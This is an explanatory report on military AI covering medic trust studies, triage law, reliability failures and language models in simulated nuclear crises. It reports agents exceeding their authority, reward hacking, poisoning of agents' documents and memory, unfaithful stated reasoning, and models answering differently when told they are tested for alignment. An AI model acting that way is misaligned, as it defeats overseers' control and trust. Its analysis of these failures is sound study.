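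The team called the first structured test of whether alignment predicts trust a dry run. Its 32 participants, who included military medics, nurses, emergency physicians and civilian paramedics, worked through scenarios about the number of lives and quality of life. They saw decisions by anonymous decision-makers and rated how much they trusted each decision-maker. The researchers found no significant relationship between alignment and trust for either attribute. They attributed this to the small number of probes, about 12 per attribute, and to scenarios that left participants unsure how to apply their own priorities.

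The dry run is weak evidence against the hypothesis. If the true correlation were 0.22, a study with 32 people and one pair of scores from each would detect it less than a quarter of the time. Several ratings per person would improve those odds, though probably not enough.

For the next study, the researchers shortened the scenarios to six probes and showed participants a standard estimate of how severe each casualty's injuries were, along with the options the machine had rejected. Alignment on the number of lives now predicted both trust and willingness to delegate, but the results for quality of life were weak or inconsistent. Because the researchers changed several things at once, it is unclear which produced the improvement.

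The team then recalculated the scores with a new method. It used data from a separate group of people who had answered both simple trade-off questions and the realistic scenarios, which showed how likely people with a given attribute value were to make each choice. Suppose 90 per cent of people with a high value choose a particular action and 40 per cent of people with a low value do. Someone with a high value is then 2.25 times as likely to choose it as someone with a low value, so a new participant who chooses it gives some evidence of having a high value. The method combines this evidence over several answers. With the new scores, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes.

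This may well be a better way to measure people, because it relies on their choices rather than experts' opinions. But the researchers developed it after quality of life had performed badly, and they applied it to the same data. Trying a new scoring method after a disappointing result gives another chance to mistake noise for a pattern. Testing the method on new participants would settle the matter for quality of life.

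McVay and colleagues did use a new group, but tested the other four attributes. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and report results for 64. After measuring each participant's attributes, they chose the available machine profiles that matched that person most and least closely. The participant then rated decisions by an aligned machine, a misaligned one and an unsteered baseline.

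| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Alignment and trust, one attribute at a time | r = 0.22 (63 people, 189 ratings) |
| Alignment and trust, several attributes together | r = 0.23 (64 people, 256 ratings) |
| Forced choice between aligned and baseline machines | 85 per cent chose the aligned one |
| Effect of alignment on that choice | Odds ratio of 2.75 |

The correlations are statistically significant, and so is the effect of alignment on the forced choice. The odds ratio means that each one-unit rise in the alignment measure multiplied the odds of preferring the aligned machine by 2.75. For a medic who was equally likely to prefer either machine, a one-unit rise would increase the probability of preferring the aligned one to about 73 per cent. Chance can't plausibly explain the 85 per cent, because even if each of the 64 medics had made only one choice, the 95 per cent confidence interval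 would run from about 74 to 92 per cent.

This is the best evidence the programme has published, because most of the participants were military medics and the effect appeared when several attributes were combined. CACI, which led the evaluation, did not build the machines, although the slides list two people from Kitware among the primary researchers.

### The British trial and cyber defence

Britain repeated the approach in October 2025 at an army barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, the trial covered merit, affiliation, quality of life and the number of lives. Researchers first measured participants' attributes at a desk and then in virtual reality. An AI played a lead medic who either shared the participant's priorities or did not, and participants decided whether they trusted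 the medic enough to delegate. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

Dstl's announcement gives no results. The results will be most useful if they can be compared with the American ones, because a medic's willingness to delegate could depend on training and on an army's customs.

DARPA originally planned to spend the second phase on mass-casualty events. That phase began in April 2025, and Kitware says it aims for "human-off-the-loop" delegation in high-stakes fields, now including cyber defence. A cyber defender has to weigh confidentiality (keeping data from outsiders), integrity (keeping it accurate) and availability (keeping the system running). For instance, disconnecting an infected server may stop a theft but also cut off the units that depend on it. Kitware is testing agents that use reinforcement learning or language models in simulated networks. *Classical AI vs.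 LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), from another part of the programme, applied the approach to a civilian field.

Cohn and colleagues believe that the principles will transfer to other military work, including command and control and rules of engagement. The move to cyber defence is a fair test of this. Some attributes, such as tolerance of risk, have an obvious counterpart in a computer network, but affiliation with a wounded soldier's unit does not. Defenders also get more feedback than medics facing a moral dilemma, since they can often find out later whether a server they disconnected was infected. When they can, the accuracy of a machine's decisions may matter more to them than whether it shares their outlook.

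### What the correlation can support

Squaring the correlations of 0.22 and 0.23 shows that alignment explains about 5 per cent of the variation in trust ratings. The study's design may have inflated the correlations, because the researchers deliberately included the most and least aligned machines. But some people give high ratings to everyone, which adds variation unrelated to the machines and lowers the correlations. The forced choice avoids that problem because each medic compares two machines directly, which may be why its result looks so much stronger.

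In the studies by Cohn and colleagues, as in Britain, participants also didn't know whether a decision-maker was a person or an AI. Blinding is good practice if the question is whether shared priorities increase trust, because it keeps feelings about AI from affecting the answer. But the programme's hypothesis concerns trust in AI, and a medic who knows that a machine is deciding may want other things from it, such as a record of its past mistakes. Repeating the experiment with participants who are told when they are judging an AI would show how much difference this knowledge makes.

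The 85 per cent result comes from a choice between an aligned machine and a baseline machine, with no option to keep the decision, so it does not show whether medics would let a machine decide at all. Suppose 100 medics took part and 85 chose the aligned machine. The figure would be the same even if 90 of the 100 would have preferred to treat the patients themselves. DARPA's launch plan included a human professional among the decision-makers that participants would compare, which would come closer to testing whether they would delegate to a machine.

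Kitware's descriptions of the programme's second phase show how a preference for delegating can be confused with actual delegation. One says the phase aims to raise "delegation preference" from 60 to 85 per cent for aligned machines compared with baseline systems. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) gives the target as raising the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI from 60 to 85 per cent. Reaching the first target would not show that the second had been reached.

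A more basic difficulty is that a machine can resemble a medic in its priorities and still make bad decisions. It might prioritise saving the most lives, as the medic would, but fail to detect internal bleeding and so treat the wrong patient. In the study that first found a link between resemblance and trust, the screen showed how severe the injuries were, so participants could concentrate on priorities. A medic under fire also has to estimate severity.

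DARPA's definition of attributes excludes competence, which the programme treats as a separate requirement. According to the medical magazine Proto (2022), systems would also have to give reliable answers that compare well with those of human decision-makers. Other researchers are working on competence. Michael Pinsky of the University of Pittsburgh told Proto about a tool that uses vital signs to predict which emergency patients will stay stable. He said it is right 80 per cent of the time, which he called better than any human method.

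Even if researchers test accuracy and alignment separately, medics may not separate them when deciding whether to trust a machine. Turek wants the alignment score to help establish appropriate trust, which works only if alignment doesn't also raise trust in machines that assess injuries badly. An experiment could check this with four machines, one for each combination of accurate or inaccurate and aligned or misaligned with the medics' values. If medics preferred the inaccurate, aligned machine to the accurate, misaligned one, a high alignment score would be a reason for caution.

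In Proto, Sara Gerke, a law professor at Penn State, called for an interpretable model for decisions in which one person may die so that another can live. She also asked whether medics would have to follow the tool when they disagreed with it. A machine that matched a medic's priorities would disagree with the medic less often, but it would be less useful as a second opinion if it also shared the medic's bias.

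### When the medic's preference is unlawful

Some of the attributes conflict with the law of war. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention (1949) forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality, political opinions and similar criteria. It adds that "Only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". The ICRC reads this to mean that nationality cannot justify treating one patient before another.

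A medic with a high affiliation focus may want to treat a lightly wounded comrade before a badly wounded enemy. A machine that copied this preference would get a high alignment score for making an unlawful choice. Merit focus raises the same problem, because it could put a victim with a broken arm ahead of an attacker who is bleeding to death. A preference for saving more lives is easier to defend on medical grounds. The case for quality of life is less clear, and Cohn and colleagues warn that a strong preference for it could push patients with severe disabilities down the list.

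The British trial asked about affiliation when all the injuries were comparable, which makes the conflict less direct because urgency doesn't decide who is treated first. Even so, always starting with one's own side is hard to reconcile with the ban on distinctions by nationality. A medic could instead treat patients in the order they arrived, or toss a coin.

Some ethicists think the law is too strict. *Caring for Compatriots* (2015) presents Michael Gross's argument that a state at war may sometimes put military necessity before medical need, for example by treating first the soldiers who can soonest fight again. *Comradery, community, and care in military medical ethics* argues that members of a small, close unit owe each other duties like those between friends, which sometimes justify treating a comrade first regardless of how severe the wounds are. *When, if ever, should military physicians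 violate a military order* observes that the Convention requires equal treatment but medics keep some discretion in practice.

These arguments are stronger for a medic than for a machine. A medic who turns to a dying friend acts once and under great pressure, which a court might take into account. A machine with a high affiliation setting would apply the same preference to every casualty, because someone chose the setting beforehand, without that pressure. A machine also has no comrades, so the duties of friendship can't excuse its preference.

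Cohn and colleagues reply that a personalised system should complement doctrine, not override it. Sensibly, their language-model system could look up official triage guidance as it worked, but they report no test of what it did when the guidance and a medic's profile prioritised different patients. McVay and colleagues could add that measuring a preference doesn't mean endorsing it, and an army that wants medics to obey Article 12 needs to know how many are inclined not to.

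As a remedy, an army could use the steering methods to fix affiliation and merit at lawful settings for everyone, and let each medic's profile determine only what the law leaves open, such as when to stop treating the present patients and search for more. If the programme's hypothesis is right, medics who strongly favour their own unit would then trust the machine less. The army could try to change those medics' preferences through training, but it could not give them a machine that matched their current preferences without breaking the rule.

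## How learned decision systems fail

An army could settle which priorities its machines should follow and still have machines that follow them unreliably. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) defines a reliable AI system as one that performs its intended function over a stated period and under stated conditions, with clear evidence that it does. To be a claim about reliability, "This drone recognises tanks 95 per cent of the time" would also have to specify the weather, the season and what counts as a failure.

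| Property | What it means for a drone that looks for tanks |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of test images that it labels correctly |
| Robustness | How little that share falls in fog or from a new angle |
| Safety | How little harm follows when it is wrong |
| Reliability | How likely the whole drone is to do its job through, say, a month of winter patrols |

A drone can have one of these properties without the others. An unarmed drone that fails to detect half the tanks is unreliable but fairly safe. An armed drone that is right 99 times in 100 is accurate, but it isn't safe if its one error is to fire on a bus full of civilians.

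### Accuracy and reliability

Two equally accurate machines can differ in dependability. Suppose machine A always succeeds at 80 per cent of its tasks and always fails at the rest, while machine B has an 80 per cent chance of success at every task. Both are 80 per cent accurate, but only A fails predictably, so a commander can learn which tasks not to give it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure the difference by running each task several times and computing (2p − 1)², where p is the task's success rate. A scores 1 on every task and B scores 0.36.

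Researchers ran 15 language models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two civilian tests, one of web research and one of customer service. The newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of attempting a task. A military staff that asks a model for the same plan twice could also get inconsistent answers, although neither test resembles a battle.

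Errors also accumulate over repeated use, as they do when planning tools are linked. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) describes an inspection system that classifies 95 per cent of images correctly. Inspecting one object can take 30 images. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is then 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 per cent.

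The classifier is also only one part of a weapon. In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to The Insider, summarising a New York Times investigation, operators sent the drone towards the station, and experimental software chose the target on the final stretch. The developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks, but better recognition of them would probably not have saved anyone, because the drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby. This account comes from Ukrainian officials and from specialists who examined the wreckage, and it may be incomplete.

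Old data can cause a disaster even when the software works as designed. On the first day of the war between the United States and Iran in 2026, a Tomahawk missile hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 168 people. Air Force Times reports that the school had once stood inside a naval compound, until a wall separated the two between 2013 and 2016. Former military officials blamed outdated data that people had entered in the Pentagon's Maven targeting system, rather than AI. The Pentagon had not yet given an official explanation.

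### Conditions unlike the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it is used in. Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate the problem with a curve that a program fits through 11 measured points. The fitted curve stays near the true one where the points are close together, but it can stray far from it in a wide gap, and a deep neural network might swing wildly there. The program still returns an answer for any value in the gap, without warning that it has no examples nearby.

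The best-documented military case is Project Maven, whose detectors had learned mostly from drone video of the Middle East. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, told The Wire China that detectors that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30 per cent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine, they failed to recognise objects in snow. They also failed to recognise tanks that had lost their turrets, so staffs couldn't use them to assess damage.

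In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson describes American staff gathering more satellite images in early 2022 and pressing the companies for better algorithms overnight. The retraining helped, and detection scores of 10 to 30 per cent began to recover, but only after a delay in the opening phase of a war, when armies most want speed. It also relied on a long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, in full view of satellites, and an enemy that hides its vehicles would supply fewer examples.

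According to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times, Maven was about 60 per cent accurate, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Air Force Times gives no bad-weather figure for the analysts, who presumably also do worse in those conditions. The software has changed since then, but Manson reports that detectors for Chinese ships still aren't as accurate as the military wants, despite an enormous collection of images. A drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking on a drone boat with one camera.

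The usual remedy is out-of-distribution detection, in which software compares each new input with the training data and refers unusual inputs to a person. The software often measures the distance between the numbers that the network computes for the new input and those it computes for the training data. The earlier delegation example depended on detecting unusual inputs in this way.

The method works best when unfamiliar inputs look different from the training data, but often they don't. Stadelmann and colleagues gave a language model a riddle that said a surgeon was a boy's father, then asked how the surgeon was related to the boy. The model answered that the surgeon was his mother, because that is the answer to a well-known version of the riddle. The question was very similar to the training data but differed in the detail that determined the answer. A tank without a turret may cause an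 error for the same reason. Stadelmann and colleagues add that such safeguards often need a lot of computing power and expertise, and that many commercial systems lack them.

A simpler precaution is to use the machine only for narrow tasks. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey argues that people can check the results of such tasks because they still have a fairly good idea of what the results should look like. But this restriction makes the machine somewhat less useful, since an army most wants help with problems too large for people to check. It also assumes that people notice the errors, which needs separate evidence.

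### Confidence that doesn't match accuracy

A wrong answer does less damage if it comes with low confidence, because someone may then check it. In 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* described a test in which an experimental Air Force program was often wrong but highly confident. The program looked for a surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor at an oblique angle. When it received data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, while its stated confidence was 90 per cent.

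Classifiers can be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs partly because of how they assign scores. A classifier with the labels "missile" and "not missile" has to divide 100 per cent between them, with no share for "unlike anything in training". Training also tends to push the scores towards 0 or 1, because the penalty for each training example keeps shrinking as the score for the correct label rises.

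Evaluators measure calibration by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − confidence|)

If all the Air Force program's answers fell into one group, its error would be |0.25 − 0.90| = 0.65.

Confidence scores also need to separate right answers from wrong ones, which a low calibration error does not guarantee. A detector that attaches 70 per cent confidence to every detection, and is right 70 per cent of the time, has a calibration error of zero, but its scores would not help an operator with time to check only ten detections choose which ten. Rabanser and colleagues also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than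 guessing. They found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved in customer service but not in web research, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. A rule that lets a machine act only above a certain confidence needs good discrimination, because the risky cases must fall below the threshold.

Engineers can correct the confidence scores using recent cases with known answers, or train several networks separately and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Both methods depend on the data used for correction or training. Correcting the Air Force program's scores with more oblique views would probably have left it overconfident about views from above, and several networks trained on those oblique views could easily have agreed on the same wrong answer.

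### Deception by an enemy

An enemy can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose, for example by altering an input so slightly that people don't notice. Suppose a simple detector multiplies each of an image's 10,000 pixels by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raises the total. The total rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which may be enough to change the label, although the picture looks the same. Deep networks are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in much the same way.

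An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate these changes exactly, and one with a similar network can often get useful results. Doing this to a vehicle in a field is harder than doing it to a digital image, because the angle and the light keep changing. Camouflage is still the better-documented form of deception in war. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He sells semi-autonomous drones, which gives his claim some credibility.

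The Washington think tank CSIS is more optimistic. Its *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* credits AI software with countering decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye, but adds that the models need continuous battlefield data as the enemy's methods change. The two accounts are compatible, because software trained on many examples of one type of netting may see through it better than a tired operator but may lose that advantage when the enemy changes the netting.

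An attacker can also corrupt a system's training data. Suppose someone adds images of missile launchers with a small yellow square on the roof, all labelled "lorry". The detector will then pass ordinary tests, which contain no yellow squares, but miss any launcher that has one. Labels are hard to keep accurate even without an attacker. Manson says that the military volunteers who first labelled Maven's images were inconsistent, and that some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the pictures. Language-model agents can also be attacked after training. Pan and colleagues cite demonstrations in which attackers influenced an agent's later actions by planting material in the documents it searches or in its stored memory.

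In adversarial training, developers generate altered inputs, label them correctly and add them to the training data. This makes those alterations less effective but protects much less against new ones, and it can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Good results in other robustness tests don't show that a model can withstand attacks. Most of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested performed well despite failing tools and reformatted data, but these faults were accidental, and the researchers deliberately excluded attacks.

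### A high score for the wrong behaviour

Some failures need neither an enemy nor a change in conditions, because the reward used in training only approximates what the designers want. Training can therefore produce behaviour that scores well without achieving their aim. In Corbett's AGAMOTTO, for example, a simulated squad collected points for approaching the enemy but killed nobody. Similarly, a supply planner rewarded for tonnes delivered might send water to the nearest depot all day and leave a distant battalion without ammunition.

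Designers can add a reward for ammunition, but the planner may then exploit another gap, such as by delivering shells of the wrong calibre. A more general remedy is to measure something the reward doesn't include, though someone has to think of the right thing to measure. In Corbett's experiment, counting kills revealed a fault that didn't show in the reward. If developers then use that count to choose between versions of the software, it becomes another target. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could game their own reliability measures in this way.

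Pan and colleagues suggest judging how a language model reached its answer as well as the answer itself, and they count a correct answer from invalid reasoning as a failure. This could catch a plan that is right by luck. But they acknowledge that the reasoning a model writes down may not match the process that produced its conclusion, so an inspector could approve an explanation that had little to do with the decision.

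### When most alarms are false

A good detector can still raise mostly false alarms if real targets are rare. Suppose there are 1,000 objects in an area, and 10 are missile launchers. The detector has a sensitivity of 95 per cent, so it flags 95 per cent of the launchers, and a specificity of 95 per cent, so it correctly ignores 95 per cent of everything else. It flags 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 launchers on average, along with 990 × 0.05 = 49.5 harmless objects. The share of its alarms that are right is

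9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 49.5) ≈ 16 per cent

An officer who hears that the detector is "95 per cent accurate" may expect nearly every alarm to be correct, even though five out of six are false. If the enemy adds 100 decoys that the detector flags as readily as launchers, the detector will raise 95 more false alarms, and only about 6 per cent of all alarms will be correct.

A second sensor can help a great deal, for example when it is as good as the first, the army acts only when both flag an object, and their errors are independent. Errors are independent if, when one sensor is wrong about an object, the other is no more likely than usual to be wrong about it.

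| Arrangement | Objects flagged | Real launchers among them | Share of alarms that are right | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 59.0 | 9.5 | 16% | 0.5 |
| Two sensors with independent errors | 11.5 | 9.0 | 78% | 1.0 |
| Two sensors that share 60% of their errors | 39.0 | 9.3 | 24% | 0.7 |
| Two copies of the same sensor and software | 59.0 | 9.5 | 16% | 0.5 |

If the sensors' errors are independent, false alarms fall from 49.5 to about 2.5, but the number of missed launchers about doubles. If the sensors share 60 per cent of their errors, most of the benefit disappears.

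Two detectors trained on the same data will probably share many errors, so engineers can't calculate the chance that both fail by multiplying their failure rates. If the people who labelled the data mistook a certain fuel lorry for a launcher, both detectors will learn to flag that lorry. If every launcher in the data stood on sand, both may miss a launcher in a forest. Even detectors that use different sensors, such as a radar and a camera, can fail together if they were trained on recordings of the same exercise. Pan and colleagues report the same problem among language-model agents, citing experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

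Errors are especially dangerous when a whole force shares them. Suppose 50 drones each have a 5 per cent chance of misclassifying a new type of ambulance as a military lorry. If their errors are independent, an average of 2.5 drones will misclassify it, and the chance that ten or more will is about one in 6,000. If all 50 run the same software and have the same view, the average is still 2.5, but there is a 5 per cent chance that all of them will be wrong.

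The standard remedy is to use diverse systems, and their training data must be diverse too. Buying from several companies isn't enough. Several companies supplied Maven's algorithms, yet Manson recalls that in Ukraine "everything that had been trained in the desert or in the Philippines quickly failed". Truly separate data are expensive, and for rare enemy equipment there may be only one set of pictures. Diverse systems will also disagree more often, so someone needs a rule for handling disagreements.

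### Choosing the test after seeing the results

A detector that never flagged anything would be right about 990 of the 1,000 objects, giving it an accuracy of 99 per cent, higher than the useful detector's 95 per cent. A developer who is allowed to choose the measure after seeing the results can therefore make almost any detector look good.

Which test result the developer reports matters just as much. Suppose a detector's true accuracy is 80 per cent and the buyer requires 85. On a test of 100 cases, the detector has about a 13 per cent chance of reaching 85 per cent by luck. If the developer runs ten such tests and reports only the best, the chance of passing rises to about 75 per cent.

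Statisticians call this practice p-hacking. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (Janssens and Middeldorp, 2026) examines it in systems that detect small drones by radar. In one of the paper's two imagined cases, a start-up wins a public contract with good results from both towns and countryside, but it has trained and checked its network only on fixed-wing drones. The network misses an attacker's drone because it has rotors.

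In the other case, an army requires 85 per cent accuracy. The manufacturer trains its network only on data from clear, dry days, and an employee manipulates the accuracy figure until it passes. The army doesn't ask how the figure was produced until after it has bought the system, and the manufacturer refuses to say, citing trade secrets. A hailstorm later sets the system off too early. The defenders have no time to reload, and they lose the base.

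Janssens and Middeldorp argue that a fixed threshold such as 85 per cent gives suppliers a reason to tweak the data. They want developers to register their research design beforehand, including the data they will use and any later updates, because p-hacking is very hard to discover afterwards. Their cases show how p-hacking could happen, but not how often it does. They also apply the term too broadly, since the start-up did not mean to mislead anyone and its problem is distribution shift. Registration would have helped the start-up's buyer only if the buyer had read the document and noticed that it didn't mention rotors. It would do little to stop an employee willing to falsify data, so buyers have a reason to keep test data that suppliers have never seen.

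### Acting outside the authority given

A machine can be accurate and well calibrated and still do something nobody authorised. Pan and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of failure, because a test of whether the machine completed a task may not show whether it exceeded its permissions along the way. They cite experiments in which agents passed tasks down a hierarchy. In some arrangements, agents in longer chains exceeded their authority more often, even when they completed more of the work.

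Commercial developers face the same problem. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a language model designed to do complex tasks without human help, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company confirmed the decision, according to a Reuters report published in The Standard as *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems described a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting when a task becomes difficult. The driverless ambulance that exceeded its limit on detours raised a similar question.

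In the customer-service test by Rabanser and colleagues, the most recent models broke the rules markedly less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. But OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse at keeping to its limits, so a commander can't assume that the next version of a model will keep to them as well as the last one did.

Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and giving it as little access as an untrusted computer account. Separate software that the agent can't override would block any action outside the agent's permissions. This works well for limits that are easy to check, such as a map boundary beyond which a drone may not fire. A ban on attacking ambulances is harder to enforce, because the blocking software would first have to recognise an ambulance, and it could make the same mistakes as the drone's classifier.

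## Language models in simulated crises

A language model that software keeps within its permissions can still give an officer bad advice, and in an international crisis that advice could help to start a war. Armies need to know what a model would recommend before a real crisis, so researchers put models into war games as national leaders or their advisers and watch whether they escalate, which means moving from words to force, or from less force to more.

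There is strong evidence that language models answer inconsistently in simulated crises. The evidence that they breach legal limits comes mostly from one experiment with models that are now old. There is little evidence on whether they escalate more than people do, because very few researchers have compared the two. People often conflate these three claims.

### How the experiments work

Rivera and colleagues built an influential crisis simulation in 2024, and Toby Drinkall adapted its design and code for *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. In these simulations, the researcher writes a scenario, a profile of each country and a list of permitted actions. In Drinkall's game, one language model plays all six countries in an air war. On each of 14 turns, the model chooses up to three of 30 actions for each country, ranging from sending a message to bombing a city. The software then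 summarises what happened, and the next turn begins with that summary. Because a model's answers vary by chance, Drinkall ran the game 30 times with each of three models.

To score escalation, researchers rank the actions on a ladder. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) uses 30 rungs, scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Nuclear threats and alerts start at 125, and the use of tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapons starts at 450. The models see descriptions of the rungs but not the scores. One common measure is the highest rung a side reached, which gives the same score to a country that fires one tactical weapon after 39 turns of restraint and a country that fires one every turn. An average would distinguish the two, but the single launch that matters most might barely raise it.

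Other researchers ask models one question at a time instead of running a game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used 151 scenarios written by experts, about half of them on escalation. In the escalation scenarios, a model recommends one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Eight models answered every version of every scenario five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. This method is easy to repeat, but no opponent replies, so it can't show how a crisis builds up.

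### Do models escalate more than people?

Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated to a statistically significant degree at the start. Peaceful actions were more common, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. This shows that models escalate in such games, but not that they escalate more than people would.

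Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. They concluded that the models' responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario" (quoted in Touchent, 2026, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*). Payne, summarizing the same study, describes the models as "significantly more aggressive" than the human participants. The original wording is weaker, because "can be" allows for conditions in which the models were no more aggressive than the experts.

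Payne's own experiment produced more alarming behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Each model played 14 sides, including both sides when it played against itself.

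| Level reached at least once | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear threats or alerts | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Tactical nuclear use | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat of strikes on the enemy's homeland | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the ladder's eight kinds of concession. The other side reduced its level of force after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

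To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear action with one up to three rungs higher on the escalation ladder. Such replacements caused both cases of all-out war listed for GPT-5.2 in the table. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Accidents may also account for some of the uses of tactical nuclear weapons.

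The rules also rewarded escalation. After each turn, territory moved towards the side that had chosen the higher rung on the escalation ladder, in proportion to the gap, so a side that made a concession usually lost ground at once. A large enough lead won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, which gave them some reason to hold back, but the game counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. People playing to win under these rules might have escalated too, but Payne had no human players to compare with the models.

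Payne contrasts the models' behaviour with the taboo against nuclear use that leaders have observed since 1945. But this compares models in a game with leaders in real crises, so both the decision-maker and the situation differ. Payne also concedes that the taboo may look strong only because few crises have tested it.

### One model in three experiments

Three of these studies tested GPT-5.2, so comparing them can show how much the situation matters. Touchent had it and eight other models make a single move, the last in a ten-round game. The model advises a country with nuclear weapons facing an opponent that has none and can't retaliate. The prompt describes the country's leaders as expecting to win and doesn't mention civilians.

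| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 faced | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question with five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | A game of up to 40 turns | 1 of 6 sides |
| Payne, with a deadline | A game with an early final turn | 8 of 8 sides |
| Touchent | One move, with no possible retaliation | 93 to 100% of runs |

The rows do not measure quite the same thing, since a long game offers many chances to launch and a single question offers only one. Even so, a fixed tendency in the model could not produce rates ranging from under 2 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The difference between Payne's two rows is also larger than chance would normally produce. If the game GPT-5.2 played against itself is left out, a split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 55 times. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else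 in those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

Some of the models Touchent tested launched strikes even when they had nothing to gain. In one version of the scenario, the model's side already controlled 55 per cent of the disputed resource against the enemy's 10 per cent, and would have won without a strike. GPT-5.2 still launched in all 30 English runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when given the same prompt.

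The claim that models escalate more than people is the weakest of the three because it depends on a single comparison with experts, made in 2024, and on games whose rules may encourage anyone to escalate. There is better evidence that some models will recommend using nuclear weapons when the rules make it the winning move.

### The same crisis, a different answer

Shrivastava and colleagues found in 2024 that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed models' decisions. Jensen and colleagues have since tested repetition on a much larger scale and found that all five answers to an escalation prompt agreed in only 43 per cent of cases.

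That figure makes the inconsistency look worse than it is, because a model that gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time would give it in all five runs in only 44 per cent of cases (0.85⁵). The more serious result is that in 24 per cent of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The rate was 13 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2.

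Some of this variation was deliberate, because the researchers shuffled the options each time and kept the models' usual randomness. A military staff could turn the randomness down to get the same answer more often, but that would only hide the model's uncertainty. Consistency also does not imply restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

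Small changes in wording can affect a model's decisions far more than rerunning the same prompt. In Touchent's version with the 55 to 10 lead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs. Adding an instruction to do all reasoning in English raised the rate to 93 per cent, while adding an instruction to reason in Japanese to the same English prompt gave a rate of 37 per cent. An officer would hardly see either instruction as changing the crisis. Touchent suggests that Japanese text carries stronger associations with the suffering that nuclear weapons cause. The model did mention moral consequences more often in Japanese, but nobody has inspected the training data to check this explanation.

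The newest models in any of these studies are just as sensitive. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompt described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost, each as either low or high. Chupilkin ran all 32 combinations ten times with each model, both as written and preceded by the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". Adding the sentence cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3 and lowered every model's average.

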